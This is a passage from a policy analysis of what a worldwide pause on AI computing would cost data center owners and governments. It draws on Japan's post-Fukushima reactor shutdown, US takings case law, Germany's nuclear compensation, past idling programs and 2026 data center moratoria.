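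The comparison with the accident is also flawed, because the figure of 130 counts only deaths from radiation. Official counts attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the hardship that followed the disaster, much of it from evacuation. The national estimate of 4,600 is still higher, but it assumes that small towns responded to prices as large cities did, and the spending data leave out people who live alone.

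Both studies suggest that how a government shares out a shortage can matter as much as the shortage itself. Japan asked everyone to use less electricity, including frail people who needed air conditioning. In a compute pause, the equivalent mistake would be to cut off a hospital's AI tools along with everything else.

### Why restarts took so long

Much of the delay came from new rules that the regulator issued in July 2013. They set tougher requirements for earthquakes, tsunamis, backup power and terrorist attacks, and each reactor needed its own review. The review of Tomari 3, in Hokkaido, took 12 years. The owner still has to finish a sea wall and hopes to restart the reactor in 2027.

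Owners could face further requirements even after the regulator approved their reactors. In 2019 the regulator ordered changes to seven reactors that had already passed, after a new analysis of a nearby volcano. It also refused to extend the deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities. Mihama 3 restarted in June 2021 but had to stop four months later because it missed that deadline. In August 2026 the regulator eased the deadline, according to the Thai news site RYT9. It said it would count the five years allowed for this work from the day a reactor starts running instead of the day the regulator approves the plans. The change spares Onagawa 2 from a shutdown in December.

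Construction went wrong at some sites. At Tokai 2, near Tokyo, workers found defects in the foundations of a sea wall in 2023. In October 2026 the owner postponed completion of the safety work from December 2026 to February 2029, as 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026) reports.

Courts could also stop a reactor that the regulator had approved. In March 2016 a district court in Otsu barred the operation of two reactors at Takahama, one of which was running at the time. A higher court lifted the order a year later.

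Local consent could take longer than any of this. METI's *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, published by Japan's industry ministry, calls the understanding of local communities essential even after the regulator has approved a plant. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Tepco's largest plant, shows how the steps can add up:

- Tepco stopped unit 7 in August 2011 and unit 6 in March 2012 for periodic inspections.
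- The regulator cleared both in December 2017, but later banned Tepco from operating them because of security failures. It lifted the ban in December 2023.
- The prefecture's governor gave his approval in November 2025.
- Unit 6 restarted on 21 January 2026.

According to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*, running both units would raise Tepco's earnings by an estimated ¥100 billion a year. The eight years between the regulator's approval and the first restart therefore cost the company very roughly ¥800 billion. Unit 7 is still off. Tepco had already postponed its restart to 2029 or 2030, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports a delay of more than a year because the anti-terrorism facility is behind schedule.

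Years of idleness left technical problems too. Tepco suspended unit 6's start-up the morning after the restart because an alarm had sounded, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026). Tepco had expected the unit to enter commercial operation by the end of February, but it did not do so until 16 April. A leak had also delayed Mihama 3's second restart. Long shutdowns make it harder to replace staff as well, because operators retire and a company with no running reactor can't give new ones experience of live operation at its own plants. The technical faults took weeks or months to fix, compared with years for the reviews, building work and local approvals.

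Restarts repeatedly took longer than forecast or promised. In July 2016 the Institute of Energy Economics thought that 19 reactors could be back by March 2018, but only five had returned to commercial operation by then. In 2022 the prime minister promised to speed up restarts so that nine reactors would run by winter and seven more by the following summer, but the government missed that target.

### Where the comparison breaks down

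Reactors can wait much longer than chips. Six of Japan's restarted reactors have passed 40 years of operation, according to JAIF, the country's nuclear industry association. Since June 2025 Japanese law has also left idle periods out of a reactor's lifetime limit, so an owner can recover the lost years at the end. Waiting still costs money. By the earlier formula for delayed income, a 14-year wait at 3 percent interest costs

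1 − 1 ÷ 1.03^14 ≈ 34 percent

of a plant's remaining value, even if it then earns exactly what it would have earned before. No law can do the same for an accelerator while better chips keep arriving. Seven years, the typical wait for the reactors that did restart, is longer than the six years over which most large owners spread the cost of a server.

Japan could also buy gas to replace its nuclear power. Gas cost more but did the same job, so most customers noticed the shutdown as a higher bill. In a worldwide compute pause, there would be nobody to buy replacement computing from. Japan's industry ministry estimated that the replacement fuel cost about 0.65 percent of GDP a year between 2011 and 2014. The earlier estimates for a one-year compute pause run from 0.3 to 2.7 percent of world output, so Japan tolerated a cost near the low end of that range for several years, but this is little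 evidence of whether any country would tolerate one near the top.

An idle reactor remains dangerous because its used fuel needs cooling for years. Japan's reactor owners had to keep crews, pumps and guards on site, which was expensive but preserved some of their ability to restart. A switched-off server rack needs no cooling, so its owner can send most of the staff home, which makes a pause cheaper to sustain and harder to reverse.

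Japan's shutdown was politically easier than an AI shutdown would be. Japan acted alone after a disaster that everyone had seen, and no treaty required the shutdown. It could restart a reactor without asking another government, and other countries gained no military advantage by keeping theirs running. Under the Scher agreement, either the United States or China could use its veto to delay a restart. But a government that feared losing an AI race could also break the agreement long before the delay grew as long as Japan's.

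### A stop with no end date

Japan's 15-year shutdown was the unplanned result of separate decisions, many of them reasonable on their own, such as requiring another test or a higher sea wall, or giving neighbors a fairer hearing. No authority had to justify keeping the whole fleet off, because each reactor stayed off until its owner had satisfied everyone involved. Businesses pressed for restarts and the government wanted them, but neither could quickly change this.

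A compute pause could last longer than planned in the same way. Data centers might first have to meet the new grid rules and install hardware locks, and nearby towns might object to reopening a site that uses so much power. The 14-week restart of a drained campus would not begin until every authority had agreed.

A long overrun would cost a chip's owner most of the chip's remaining earnings. Suppose that a planned two-year pause lasted four years and five months, the time between the accident and Sendai 1's restart. An H100 that was one year old at the start would have about seven months left of the six-year earning life in the earlier example. If hardware progress had continued during the pause, the chip could still earn about $7,000, compared with $68,500 without a pause.

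An automatic release date would reduce this risk because data centers could restart unless governments agreed to extend the shutdown. Owners and lenders would want such a date anyway. The law could also set the restart requirements before the shutdown and give each reviewer a deadline. But if the date arrived while the danger that prompted the shutdown remained, governments that could not agree on an extension would have to let the machines run.

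## Would owners have to be compensated, and how?

A two-year pause that ended on time would cost the owner of the reference campus between $0.8 billion and $2.0 billion in lost value. US courts probably wouldn't make the government pay for this if the machines stayed in place, but they might if crews removed them. Either way, a lawsuit could take longer than most owners could wait, so their compensation would depend largely on what the pause law offered.

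### Physical and regulatory takings

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". In a physical taking, the government seizes or occupies the property and must pay for it, however good its reasons. In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property, but a rule restricts its use so severely that a court treats the rule as a seizure.

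Courts decide most claims for compensation over a regulation by weighing three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and what kind of action the government took. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court required payment whenever a rule permanently destroys all the value of a piece of land, but a 95 percent loss would not qualify. The Court added that owners of movable property, which would include chips, should expect that a new rule might make it worthless.

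### Gold mines and a plutonium plant

The closest precedent for an idling order dates from October 1942, when the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close. The board hoped that their machinery and skilled miners would move to copper mines, but few miners did. Operators had to stop new work within seven days and nearly all other work within 60, though they could keep maintaining the mines. Small mines were exempt. The order lasted almost 33 months.

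The owners sued, and the government estimated that it might owe them $30 million to $60 million. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the order was not a taking, because it was temporary and the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment. A sealed campus would be much the same, since its owner keeps the machines and can look after them.

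However, when the government seized a coal mine in 1943 to avert a strike and ran it itself, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that this was a taking. A government that took over a data center to serve hospitals would probably owe the owner compensation, even if it owed nothing to owners whose data centers it only shut down.

In a later case, the government's motive was closer to that of an AI pause. Allied-General Nuclear Services built a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to recover plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1977 President Carter put off such work indefinitely because he feared it would help spread nuclear weapons, and regulators stopped considering the plant's license. The company sought $500 million in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, according to Yannello.

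The company lost on two grounds, according to the government's brief in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States of America* (1988). The appeals court held that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public. It also held that the company had built the plant knowing it might never get a license. Officials had encouraged the project but had not promised a license.

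The first ground would help a government that could show a real danger from AI. The second is weaker today because an American data center needs no federal license to run AI. It would become stronger if Congress passed a registration law that let the government idle sites, since anyone who built a data center afterward would know the risk. Preparing a pause button early, as Buterin proposes, could reduce later claims for compensation.

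### Why a chip is not like a vacant lot

Owners would have a better argument for compensation if the pause were long. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners challenged two moratoria that together stopped them from building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Supreme Court refused to treat every temporary ban as a taking. It treated a ban's length as one factor among several, but said a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

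The Court reasoned in part that land regains its value as soon as a ban ends. If better chips keep arriving, the reference campus's hardware would lose about 53 percent of its remaining value in two years and would not regain it when the ban ended. Chief Justice Rehnquist's dissent would also help owners. He pointed out that the government would have had to pay rent if it had leased the land for the same period, and that the landowners were no better off under a ban.

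*First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) also partly favors owners. If a court finds that a temporary rule was a taking, the government must pay for the time the rule was in force, even if it repeals the rule. But the church that won this ruling received nothing, because the California courts then decided that the county's flood-safety rule had not been a taking.

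Courts normally measure the loss against the whole property. With $3.3 billion of hardware value and $1.5 billion of buildings and plant, the reference campus would lose

$2.0 billion ÷ $4.8 billion ≈ 42 percent

of its value in two years if hardware progress continued, or 17 percent if it stopped. Neither loss looks large enough to win without help from the other two factors. If the pause ran on for four years and five months, the H100 in the earlier example would lose about 90 percent of its remaining cash, and its owner would have a much stronger case.

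### Raisins and removal

Owners would find it easier to win compensation if the government removed their chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that movable property has the same protection from seizure as land. The case concerned a program to support raisin prices, which required growers to hand over part of their crop, as much as 47 percent in one year. When the Horne family refused, the government fined them the value of the missing raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty. The Court ruled that the program was a physical taking.

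The government could reply that it took ownership of the raisins, whereas chips in bonded storage would still belong to their owner. But the owner would have lost possession as well as use. If a court valued two years' use of the reference campus's hardware at pre-pause rents, it could award about $2 billion. Labor, trucks and storage would cost about $6 million, so legal liability could be by far the largest cost of removing the hardware instead of using seals.

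Seals are harder to classify. The government once had to pay after freezing silk in its owners' hands until it could requisition it. The lower court in *Central Eureka Mining Company v. United States* relied on that dispute, but the Supreme Court overturned the lower court's ruling. A pause that promised to release the hardware would also differ from a freeze meant to lead to seizure.

Requiring data centers to admit inspectors raises a smaller compensation problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by making farms admit union organizers, but it said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally don't require payment.

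| Method | Closest case | Likely result in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Order to switch off, or an on-chip lock | Central Eureka | No automatic payment, stronger claims in a long pause |
| Seals on the racks | Central Eureka, the silk freeze | Probably the same, with more room for argument |
| Resident inspectors | Cedar Point | Probably no payment if the inspections are reasonable |
| Removal to bonded storage | Horne | Payment likely |
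| Removal of power shelves only | Horne | Payment for the shelves, dispute over the idle chips |
| Government operation for permitted uses | Pewee Coal | Payment likely |

Other businesses, such as chipmakers, builders and equipment suppliers, would probably have little chance of winning compensation in court. One of Allied-General's suppliers also sued, and the appeals court held that losing a customer is "not a taking", according to the U.S. Department of Justice (1988).

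Scher and colleagues, discussing a different kind of agreement, suggest that the United States could gather scattered chips through eminent domain, the power to buy property without the owner's consent. Owners would then be paid when their chips were removed. Otherwise, they might wait a long time. The gold mine ruling came almost 16 years after the order, far longer than the reference campus's cash reserve would last.

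### Germany paid after ten years

Germany extended the permitted lives of its nuclear plants in 2010, then reversed the decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and closed several plants early. The Constitutional Court upheld the nuclear phase-out but required partial compensation, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The court had to tell lawmakers twice to provide it, in December 2016 and September 2020, according to RWE (2021), one of the four companies involved.

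The 2016 ruling held that the exit was not an expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing and the owners had lost only the right to use their property. But the law still treated some owners unfairly, because two companies could no longer produce electricity that an earlier law had entitled them to produce, and some owners had invested in their plants because of the 2010 extension.

The settlement of March 2021 followed those lines. The terms in the environment ministry's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU* come to about €2.43 billion:

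- **Lost output:** €2,285 million, mostly at €33.22 for each megawatt-hour that the companies could no longer generate.
- **Wasted investment:** €142.5 million for spending that relied on the extension.

In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits. A similar rule for AI would favor owners who had a government's promise that they could operate for a certain period, or who had built at its request. Most data center owners have no such promise, so the German approach would give them less than their full lost profit, and possibly nothing.

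### Foreign investors and Chinese miners

The settlement also ended an international arbitration in which Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state, had sought more than €4 billion from Germany. Vattenfall brought the case under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign energy investors bring claims before a private tribunal. German companies couldn't use the treaty against their own government.

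Many investment treaties offer similar protection, so a foreign owner of an idled campus might have a claim where a domestic owner would not, though its success would be uncertain. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a tribunal rejected a Canadian company's claim over California's ban on a gasoline additive. It reasoned that a fair rule with a public purpose is normally not an expropriation unless the government has made the investor a specific promise. A tax agreement with a data center might include such a promise. Governments could avoid these claims by waiving them against one another in the agreement that creates the pause.

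China moved to end cryptocurrency mining in 2021 without announcing any compensation for miners. In June, authorities in Sichuan province gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mines. In September, national regulators banned new mining projects and ordered existing ones phased out. Miners could still sell their machines or ship them abroad. A worldwide pause would remove that option, so the same policy would be much harsher on the owners of accelerators.

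### Six ways to share the loss

Governments can pay more than the courts require. The table shows what six compensation schemes would cost for the reference campus over two years. Holding cost here means interest, cold-idle upkeep and the minimum power bill, which together come to $230 million a year.

| Scheme | What the owner gets | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Full lost profit | Lost value plus upkeep and power bills | $0.9 billion to $2.1 billion |
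| Holding cost only | Its unavoidable bills | $460 million |
| Rent for reserve capacity | A fee for keeping the site warm and ready | About $520 million if it covers all costs |
| Loan guarantee | Lenders that are more willing to wait | Nothing without a default, $2.4 billion at most |
| Debt standstill | Postponed loan payments | Almost nothing |
| Payment at restart | Its holding cost with 5 percent interest, once the machines run | About $470 million |

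Paying owners their full lost profit would be the hardest option to administer, because nobody can observe the rents they would have earned without the pause. The cost more than doubles if hardware progress is assumed to continue, and an owner would always claim that it would have continued. Reimbursing interest and power bills would be easier to check, but owners with more debt would receive more money for identical machines. A fixed payment per megawatt would avoid rewarding heavy borrowing.

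Paying owners rent to keep idle data centers ready makes sense only if a government wants a fast restart. If sites restart in stages, the last group doesn't need to be ready on the first day. The government could instead pay owners at restart, which would give them a reason to keep the coolant clean and the halls dry, but a neocloud could go bankrupt before the money arrived.

A debt standstill costs taxpayers little because lenders bear the cost of waiting. In 1943 the Senate passed a similar measure to protect owners of the gold mines from creditors, but the House never voted on it, according to the Supreme Court. Combining a standstill with upkeep payments would keep the reference campus intact for two years at a cost of $76 million, though its debt would continue to grow.

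### When the United States paid farmers to stop

The Payment-in-Kind program of 1983 shows how an idling payment can go wrong. The government held huge surpluses of grain and cotton, and prices were low, so it offered farmers some of the surplus if they left land unplanted. Farmers received 95 percent of their normal yield for wheat and 80 percent for other crops, according to *The Payment-in-Kind (PIK) Program* (McMinimy 1983). Those who wanted to idle all their eligible land had to bid the percentage they would accept.

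Far more farmers joined the Payment-in-Kind program than the government expected, so it ran short of the crops it had promised them and had to buy more at a premium. *Department of Agriculture's Payment-in-Kind Program* (Crowley, 1983) gives the example of a farmer with 50,000 bushels of corn pledged against a government loan, who could hand over 40,000, keep 10,000 and have the whole loan forgiven.

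Crowley, who worked for Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), put the land enrolled in PIK at about 48 million acres. But only 15.75 million acres went out of production as a result of the program, and it cost $9.8 billion to $10.9 billion, according to GAO's *1983 Payment-in-Kind Program Overview* (1985). At the midpoint, that is

$10.35 billion ÷ 48 million ≈ $216

per enrolled acre, but $657 for each acre that PIK actually idled. Presumably, farmers would have left much of the other land unplanted anyway, since other programs were already paying them to do so.

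The law limited farm payments to $50,000 per person, but the Agriculture Department decided that the limit didn't cover payments in crops, a decision GAO later concluded was wrong. Crowley's team looked at 708 participants chosen for their large size and found an average payment of $175,000, with seven farms due more than $2 million each. Because of how the farms were chosen, the average isn't a good guide to what ordinary participants received. GAO's *Farm Programs* estimated that an alternative paying cash and enforcing the $50,000 limit would have cost $3.7 billion less from 1983 through 1986.

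PIK paid nothing to the businesses that sold farmers seed, fertilizer and machinery. McMinimy cites government estimates that these suppliers would lose $4.9 billion to $7 billion in sales in 1983. PIK and a severe drought that summer cut the corn harvest by about half and pushed prices up much sooner than planned.

A compute pause would be compulsory, so owners couldn't enroll only their worst machines. But they could still claim compensation for hardware that would have earned little, such as unsold servers or chips close to retirement. An authority could limit this by paying only for machines that had customers in the months before the pause. It would also need to cap payments per corporate group, because a large company could otherwise split its sites among special-purpose companies and collect the maximum for each.

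If factories kept making chips for a sealed stockpile, governments could copy the payment in kind by giving owners new accelerators at restart instead of cash. At $50,000 each, 42,000 accelerators would cover the reference campus's $2.1 billion loss. This would compensate owners whose chips the new ones had made obsolete, but it would also put more computing power into use just when governments might want a gradual restart.

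### What two schemes would cost worldwide

A 90 percent cut would idle the equivalent of 343 reference campuses. Paying only their holding cost would come to

343 × $230 million ≈ $79 billion a year.

The table compares this with full lost profit. The last column leaves out the five largest owners, which own 71 percent of the computing power, because they could probably cover their own costs.

| Scheme, two-year pause | All owners | Without the five largest |
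|---|---|---|
| Holding cost only | $158 billion | $46 billion |
| Full lost profit, hardware progress stops | $310 billion | $90 billion |
| Full lost profit, hardware progress continues | $720 billion | $209 billion |

These totals assume that every site has the same prices and debts as the reference campus. They are probably too high for owners with older machines or little debt, and too low for sites built at 2026 prices. The yearly holding cost for all idled sites together is about 8 percent of the almost $1 trillion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments to put into data centers in 2026.

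Each government would probably pay for the sites on its own territory. If two-thirds of the idled machines were in the United States, its share of the holding cost would be about $53 billion a year, or somewhat less than 1 percent of federal spending. Leaving out the five largest owners would cut this to about $15 billion if they owned the same share of American machines as of machines worldwide. A legislature could exclude them only if the payments were voluntary, because if a court found a taking, owners would have the same right to compensation regardless of their wealth.

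Users of the surviving machines could also contribute. A 90 percent cut would leave about 3,810 MW running. If scarcity raised rents there from the lowest five-year contract price, $9.7 million per megawatt a year, to the $40 million of short contracts, the owners would earn an extra

3,810 × $30.3 million ≈ $115 billion a year.

A levy on that gain could cover the holding cost of every idled campus. It would raise much less if governments reserved the machines for hospitals and other users who couldn't pay such prices.

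### Would payment encourage overbuilding?

A promise of compensation makes a risky investment safer. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance of a two-year pause soon after a campus opens. Without compensation, their expected loss is 20 percent of the $2.1 billion in lost profit, or $420 million, which might lead some of them to build less. A promise to cover all lost profit would remove that deterrent and act as a $420 million subsidy for a $4 billion campus. Investors would then build more, so a pause would idle more hardware and cost more. Paying only holding costs would reduce the subsidy to $92 million and leave shareholders with most of the risk.

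The law could limit compensation to hardware installed and registered by a certain date, so anyone who built later would do so at their own risk. The date would have to be no later than the day the government announced the plan, because a later one would start a rush to install chips. Owners with half-built sites would object, and lawmakers might reimburse money already spent under binding contracts, as Germany did for investments that relied on its extension of nuclear reactor lifetimes.

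The share of hardware protected would fall quickly, however. If the installed stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, hardware from before the cut-off would make up at most 40 percent of computing power after one year and 16 percent after two, so a pause that began then would leave most machines unprotected.

Owners could instead pay for their protection in advance, through a yearly fee on each registered accelerator. If we assume a 5 percent chance each year of a two-year pause, the fund would need to collect 5 percent of the reference campus's $460 million in holding costs, which is $23 million a year, or $460 per accelerator. But a pause would hit every owner at once, so a young fund would run out almost immediately and the government would have to lend it the rest.

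## Would the costs end a pause early?

A government could begin a two-year pause in good faith and abandon it after ten months because bankruptcies and layoffs made continuing look too expensive. It could also keep the machines off long after the danger had passed. The 2010 US ban on deepwater oil drilling had both problems to a small degree. The government lifted it seven weeks early, but drillers then waited more than four months for the first new permit.

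### Why a good plan can be hard to keep

Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if it is best to announce in advance but tempting to abandon when the time comes to bear its cost. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a well-informed government with steady aims can face this problem. In one of their examples, society is better off if nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build there, and a promise never to build dams would deter them only if they believed it.

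Their two-period model shows what goes wrong. Let *S* be the benefit to society, *π₂* the policy in the second period, and *x₁* and *x₂* what people do in each period. *X₁* and *X₂* describe how those choices respond to policy. A government that waits until the second period to decide will choose *π₂* so that

(∂*S*/∂*x₂*)(∂*X₂*/∂*π₂*) + ∂*S*/∂*π₂* = 0.

The best plan made at the start has one more term on the left:

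(∂*X₁*/∂*π₂*) × [∂*S*/∂*x₁* + (∂*S*/∂*x₂*)(∂*X₂*/∂*x₁*)].

The term's first factor measures how much people's early choices depend on the later policy they expect. By the second period people have already made those choices, so the government ignores the term. If expectations had no effect on those choices, the term would be zero and the original plan would still be the best one.

Suppose a two-year pause brings the world a benefit worth $1 trillion when it is completed, and nothing if it stops early. The figure is arbitrary, because nobody knows how to price the danger. At the earlier low estimate of about $36 billion a month, the pause would cost the economy $864 billion, so it is worth starting. After a year, the remaining cost is only $432 billion for the same $1 trillion benefit, which makes the case for continuing stronger than the case for starting was. A delayed benefit alone therefore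 doesn't make a pause time-inconsistent.

Owners' expectations can change the cost. An owner who expects the pause to last the full two years saves enough cash to get through it and agrees on terms with its lenders. One who expects the government to give in after a year saves only enough for a year. If most owners do that, a wave of bankruptcies might raise the cost to, say, $100 billion a month in the second year.

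| Months completed | Still to pay, prepared owners | Still to pay, unprepared owners | Benefit still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $864 billion | $1,632 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 12 | $432 billion | $1,200 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 15 | $324 billion | $900 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 18 | $216 billion | $600 billion | $1,000 billion |

If owners haven't prepared, the government does best to end the pause at month 12, as the owners expected. If it could hold out until month 15, completing the pause would be worthwhile again. The owner of a data center with heavy debts and thin reserves is relying on a rescue, like the owner of a house on a flood plain.

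Real governments may also be shortsighted, which Kydland and Prescott stress is not the cause of the problem in their model. The United States elects its House of Representatives every two years, so a two-year pause would almost always include an election. Officials who expected to lose would bear the blame for the monthly cost and leave the benefit to their successors.

Stopping early can also be the right decision. If the first year had already delivered 60 percent of the benefit, the remaining $400 billion would be less than the $432 billion cost of a second year, even if owners had prepared.

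### Costs already paid and costs still to come

A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover, so it shouldn't affect whether a pause continues. If hardware progress continues, the reference campus loses about $1.0 billion of value in its first idle year and another $0.8 billion in its second. After the first year, only the $0.8 billion should count in the decision. It would be a mistake for an owner to demand a restart because of the billion already lost, or for an official to insist on finishing the pause because the country has already suffered for a year.

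Debt makes the distinction between past spending and new bills harder to see. The owner of the reference campus spent $4 billion before the pause and can't undo that. If it paid in cash, its bills in the first idle year are about $38 million for staff, upkeep and electricity, including the minimum power charge. If it borrowed 60 percent of the money, it also owes $437 million in interest and principal that year, for a total of $475 million. The machines and the economic loss are the same in both cases, but the borrower needs more than twelve times as much cash because it is still making monthly payments on what it spent before the pause.

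Most of that $437 million isn't a new cost to the country as a whole, because lenders receive what the owner pays. A default could create new costs, though. A bankrupt owner might stop looking after its coolant, or a lender that isn't repaid might cut its loans to other businesses. A government deciding whether to continue the pause should count that damage but not the debt payments. The owner will still lobby over the full $437 million, because it has to pay all of it.

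### Who would push, and which way

Neoclouds would probably press hardest for an early end. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) describes how some were in trouble in October 2026 even without a pause. CoreWeave had 51 data centers and $72 billion of liabilities. One of its bonds yielded more than 15 percent, and bond prices implied a more than 60 percent chance that it would miss payments, though its chief executive called the market moves irrational. The company leases buildings for 15 years or more but rents out computing for shorter periods. Worldwide AI debt issuance had also fallen from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, so a neocloud could credibly warn that it would fail within months.

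Other groups would have more mixed interests:

- **Lenders** would be split between those that could afford to wait and funds that needed cash at once.
- **Chipmakers** lose new orders, and restarting old machines wouldn't bring those back. They might fight harder to keep their factories running than to end the pause.
- **Building unions** lose work only if construction stops, so they might tolerate a pause that let builders finish the shells and power systems.
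- **Security officials** would worry that a rival might cheat and restart first.

A utility with an 85 percent minimum charge would still collect most of the payment for its lines during a pause, so it would have little reason to object. Owners whose holding costs are covered would also object less, and residents who never wanted a data center might welcome the reduced noise.

The owners of machines that stay on would have the strongest commercial reason to prolong a pause. They could earn an extra $115 billion a year from scarcity, by the earlier estimate. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. By that reasoning, neoclouds would lobby to end the pause and the owners of permitted machines would lobby to prolong it, while AI users and people who fear AI would have less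 influence despite being far more numerous.

### The drilling ban of 2010

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded off Louisiana, killing 11 people and starting an enormous oil spill. On 28 May the US Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended most new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, but existing wells kept producing. Fewer than 10,000 of the Gulf of Mexico's 80,000 offshore workers worked on the affected rigs, according to *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a report by several federal agencies.

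The first threat to the ban came from the courts. Companies that serve offshore rigs sued on 7 June, and a federal judge blocked the ban 15 days later. Salazar complied, then issued a new suspension on 12 July that banned drilling based on the equipment used instead of the water depth. It was due to run until 30 November, but he could lift it sooner if there had been enough progress on drilling safety, containing runaway wells and the supply of spill-response equipment.

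The Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010) predicted that the drilling moratorium would cost billions of dollars in lost activity, and a preliminary Interior Department analysis put temporary job losses at 23,000. In September, federal agencies estimated that drilling operators would spend $1.8 billion less over the six months and that the region would temporarily have up to 8,000 to 12,000 fewer jobs. The spending estimate was not far from the institute's forecast, but the estimated job losses were only a third to a half of the department's first figure.

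The main reason was that contractors kept most of their crews, and almost all the deepwater rigs stayed in the Gulf. This was probably worthwhile because the ban was short and had a known end date. In the five Louisiana parishes that support most deepwater drilling, employment rose 0.7 percent between April and July. Across three states, only 820 of more than 300,000 continuing claims for unemployment benefits mentioned the ban.

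These numbers may understate the harm. They came from the administration that had imposed the ban, self-employed workers couldn't claim benefits, and the oil cleanup was creating jobs in the same towns. The agencies also expected small businesses to suffer more than large ones.

Salazar lifted the ban on 12 October, after 137 of its planned 186 days. The Department of the Interior pointed to new safety rules, better containment equipment, and spill-response crews who had become available since BP's well was sealed (*Salazar*, 2010). But the administration was also under pressure from business leaders (Hoch, *Ban Lifted on Deep Water Oil Drilling*, 2010) and Gulf states (Petroleum News). A judge was weighing another challenge to the ban, and midterm elections were less than a month away (Daly, *Obama Administration Lifts Deepwater Drilling Ban*, 2010).

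The measured costs were too small to explain the early end on their own. The official reasons are plausible, since the July order had allowed for early release and the well was sealed in September. But when the moratorium ended, the department was still setting up a system to guarantee containment equipment, and NRDC's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) called the decision premature because nobody yet knew what had caused the blowout. Politics may therefore have affected the date, though nobody can show by how much.

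Salazar turned the unfinished work into conditions for restarting drilling. Each company had to show that it could get containment equipment quickly, its chief executive had to certify that it followed the rules, and inspectors would visit every operation. The oil industry feared that these conditions would amount to what Green (2010), in *Moratorium Lifted but Concerns Remain about De Facto Ban*, called a "de facto ban". The first permit for a well of the kind the ban had stopped came on 28 February 2011, 139 days after the ban ended. That wait was slightly longer than the ban.

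### The moratoria of 2026

A wave of data center moratoria in 2026 shows who might support or oppose a compute pause. The moratoria stop only new building, so they may even help existing owners by keeping out competitors.

New York went furthest. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for up to a year for new data centers that can use 50 MW or more, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026). A technology lobby group called twelve months "far too long", and the plumbers' and pipefitters' union said the pause "kills good-paying union jobs", WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports. Yet by early December, lawmakers were saying the moratorium didn't go far enough, and a bill to regulate data centers more tightly was on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban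 (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

Voters elsewhere were just as hostile to new sites. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and 77 percent of voters overall rejected data center development (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). An organizer in Florida told Mahoney that residents almost always brought up their utility bills.

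Companies and unions have begun to organize against these limits. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone and several building unions formed the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans campaigns in seven states. The alliance offers to help write standards, hoping to avoid moratoria. Its poll in Ohio found that 67 percent of people viewed data centers unfavorably and 18 percent favorably, but that opinion reversed if the centers promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. An industry poll warrants some caution, but it suggests that some opponents might accept data centers in return for such benefits. Developers have also started suing local governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*.

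Jared Bernstein, who was President Biden's chief economist, and Ron Bloom, who helped lead the 2009 rescue of the US car industry, want such a bargain. *The Data Center Pause We Need* (Bernstein and Bloom 2026) proposes pausing new data centers and using the time to negotiate union agreements covering wages and training on each project, enforceable benefits for host communities, and more American-made equipment. Bernstein and Bloom hope the deal will win support from both construction workers and neighbors, who are now on opposite sides.

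New York's experience suggests that unions would be hard to win over. The state's building trades council, which represents 200,000 workers, opposed the legislature's moratorium bill even though it included strong labor standards, according to Newsday. Good wages on future projects would not replace the pay workers lose during a moratorium. Nevada's unions are divided, with some wanting more data centers and others wanting a moratorium, according to The Nevada Independent's *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (2026).

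Support for these moratoria is weak evidence that people would support idling existing machines. Voters can block a data center nearby and keep using AI services that run elsewhere. A worldwide pause would take most of those services away, and in some places it could raise electricity bills.

### When a pause outlasts its purpose

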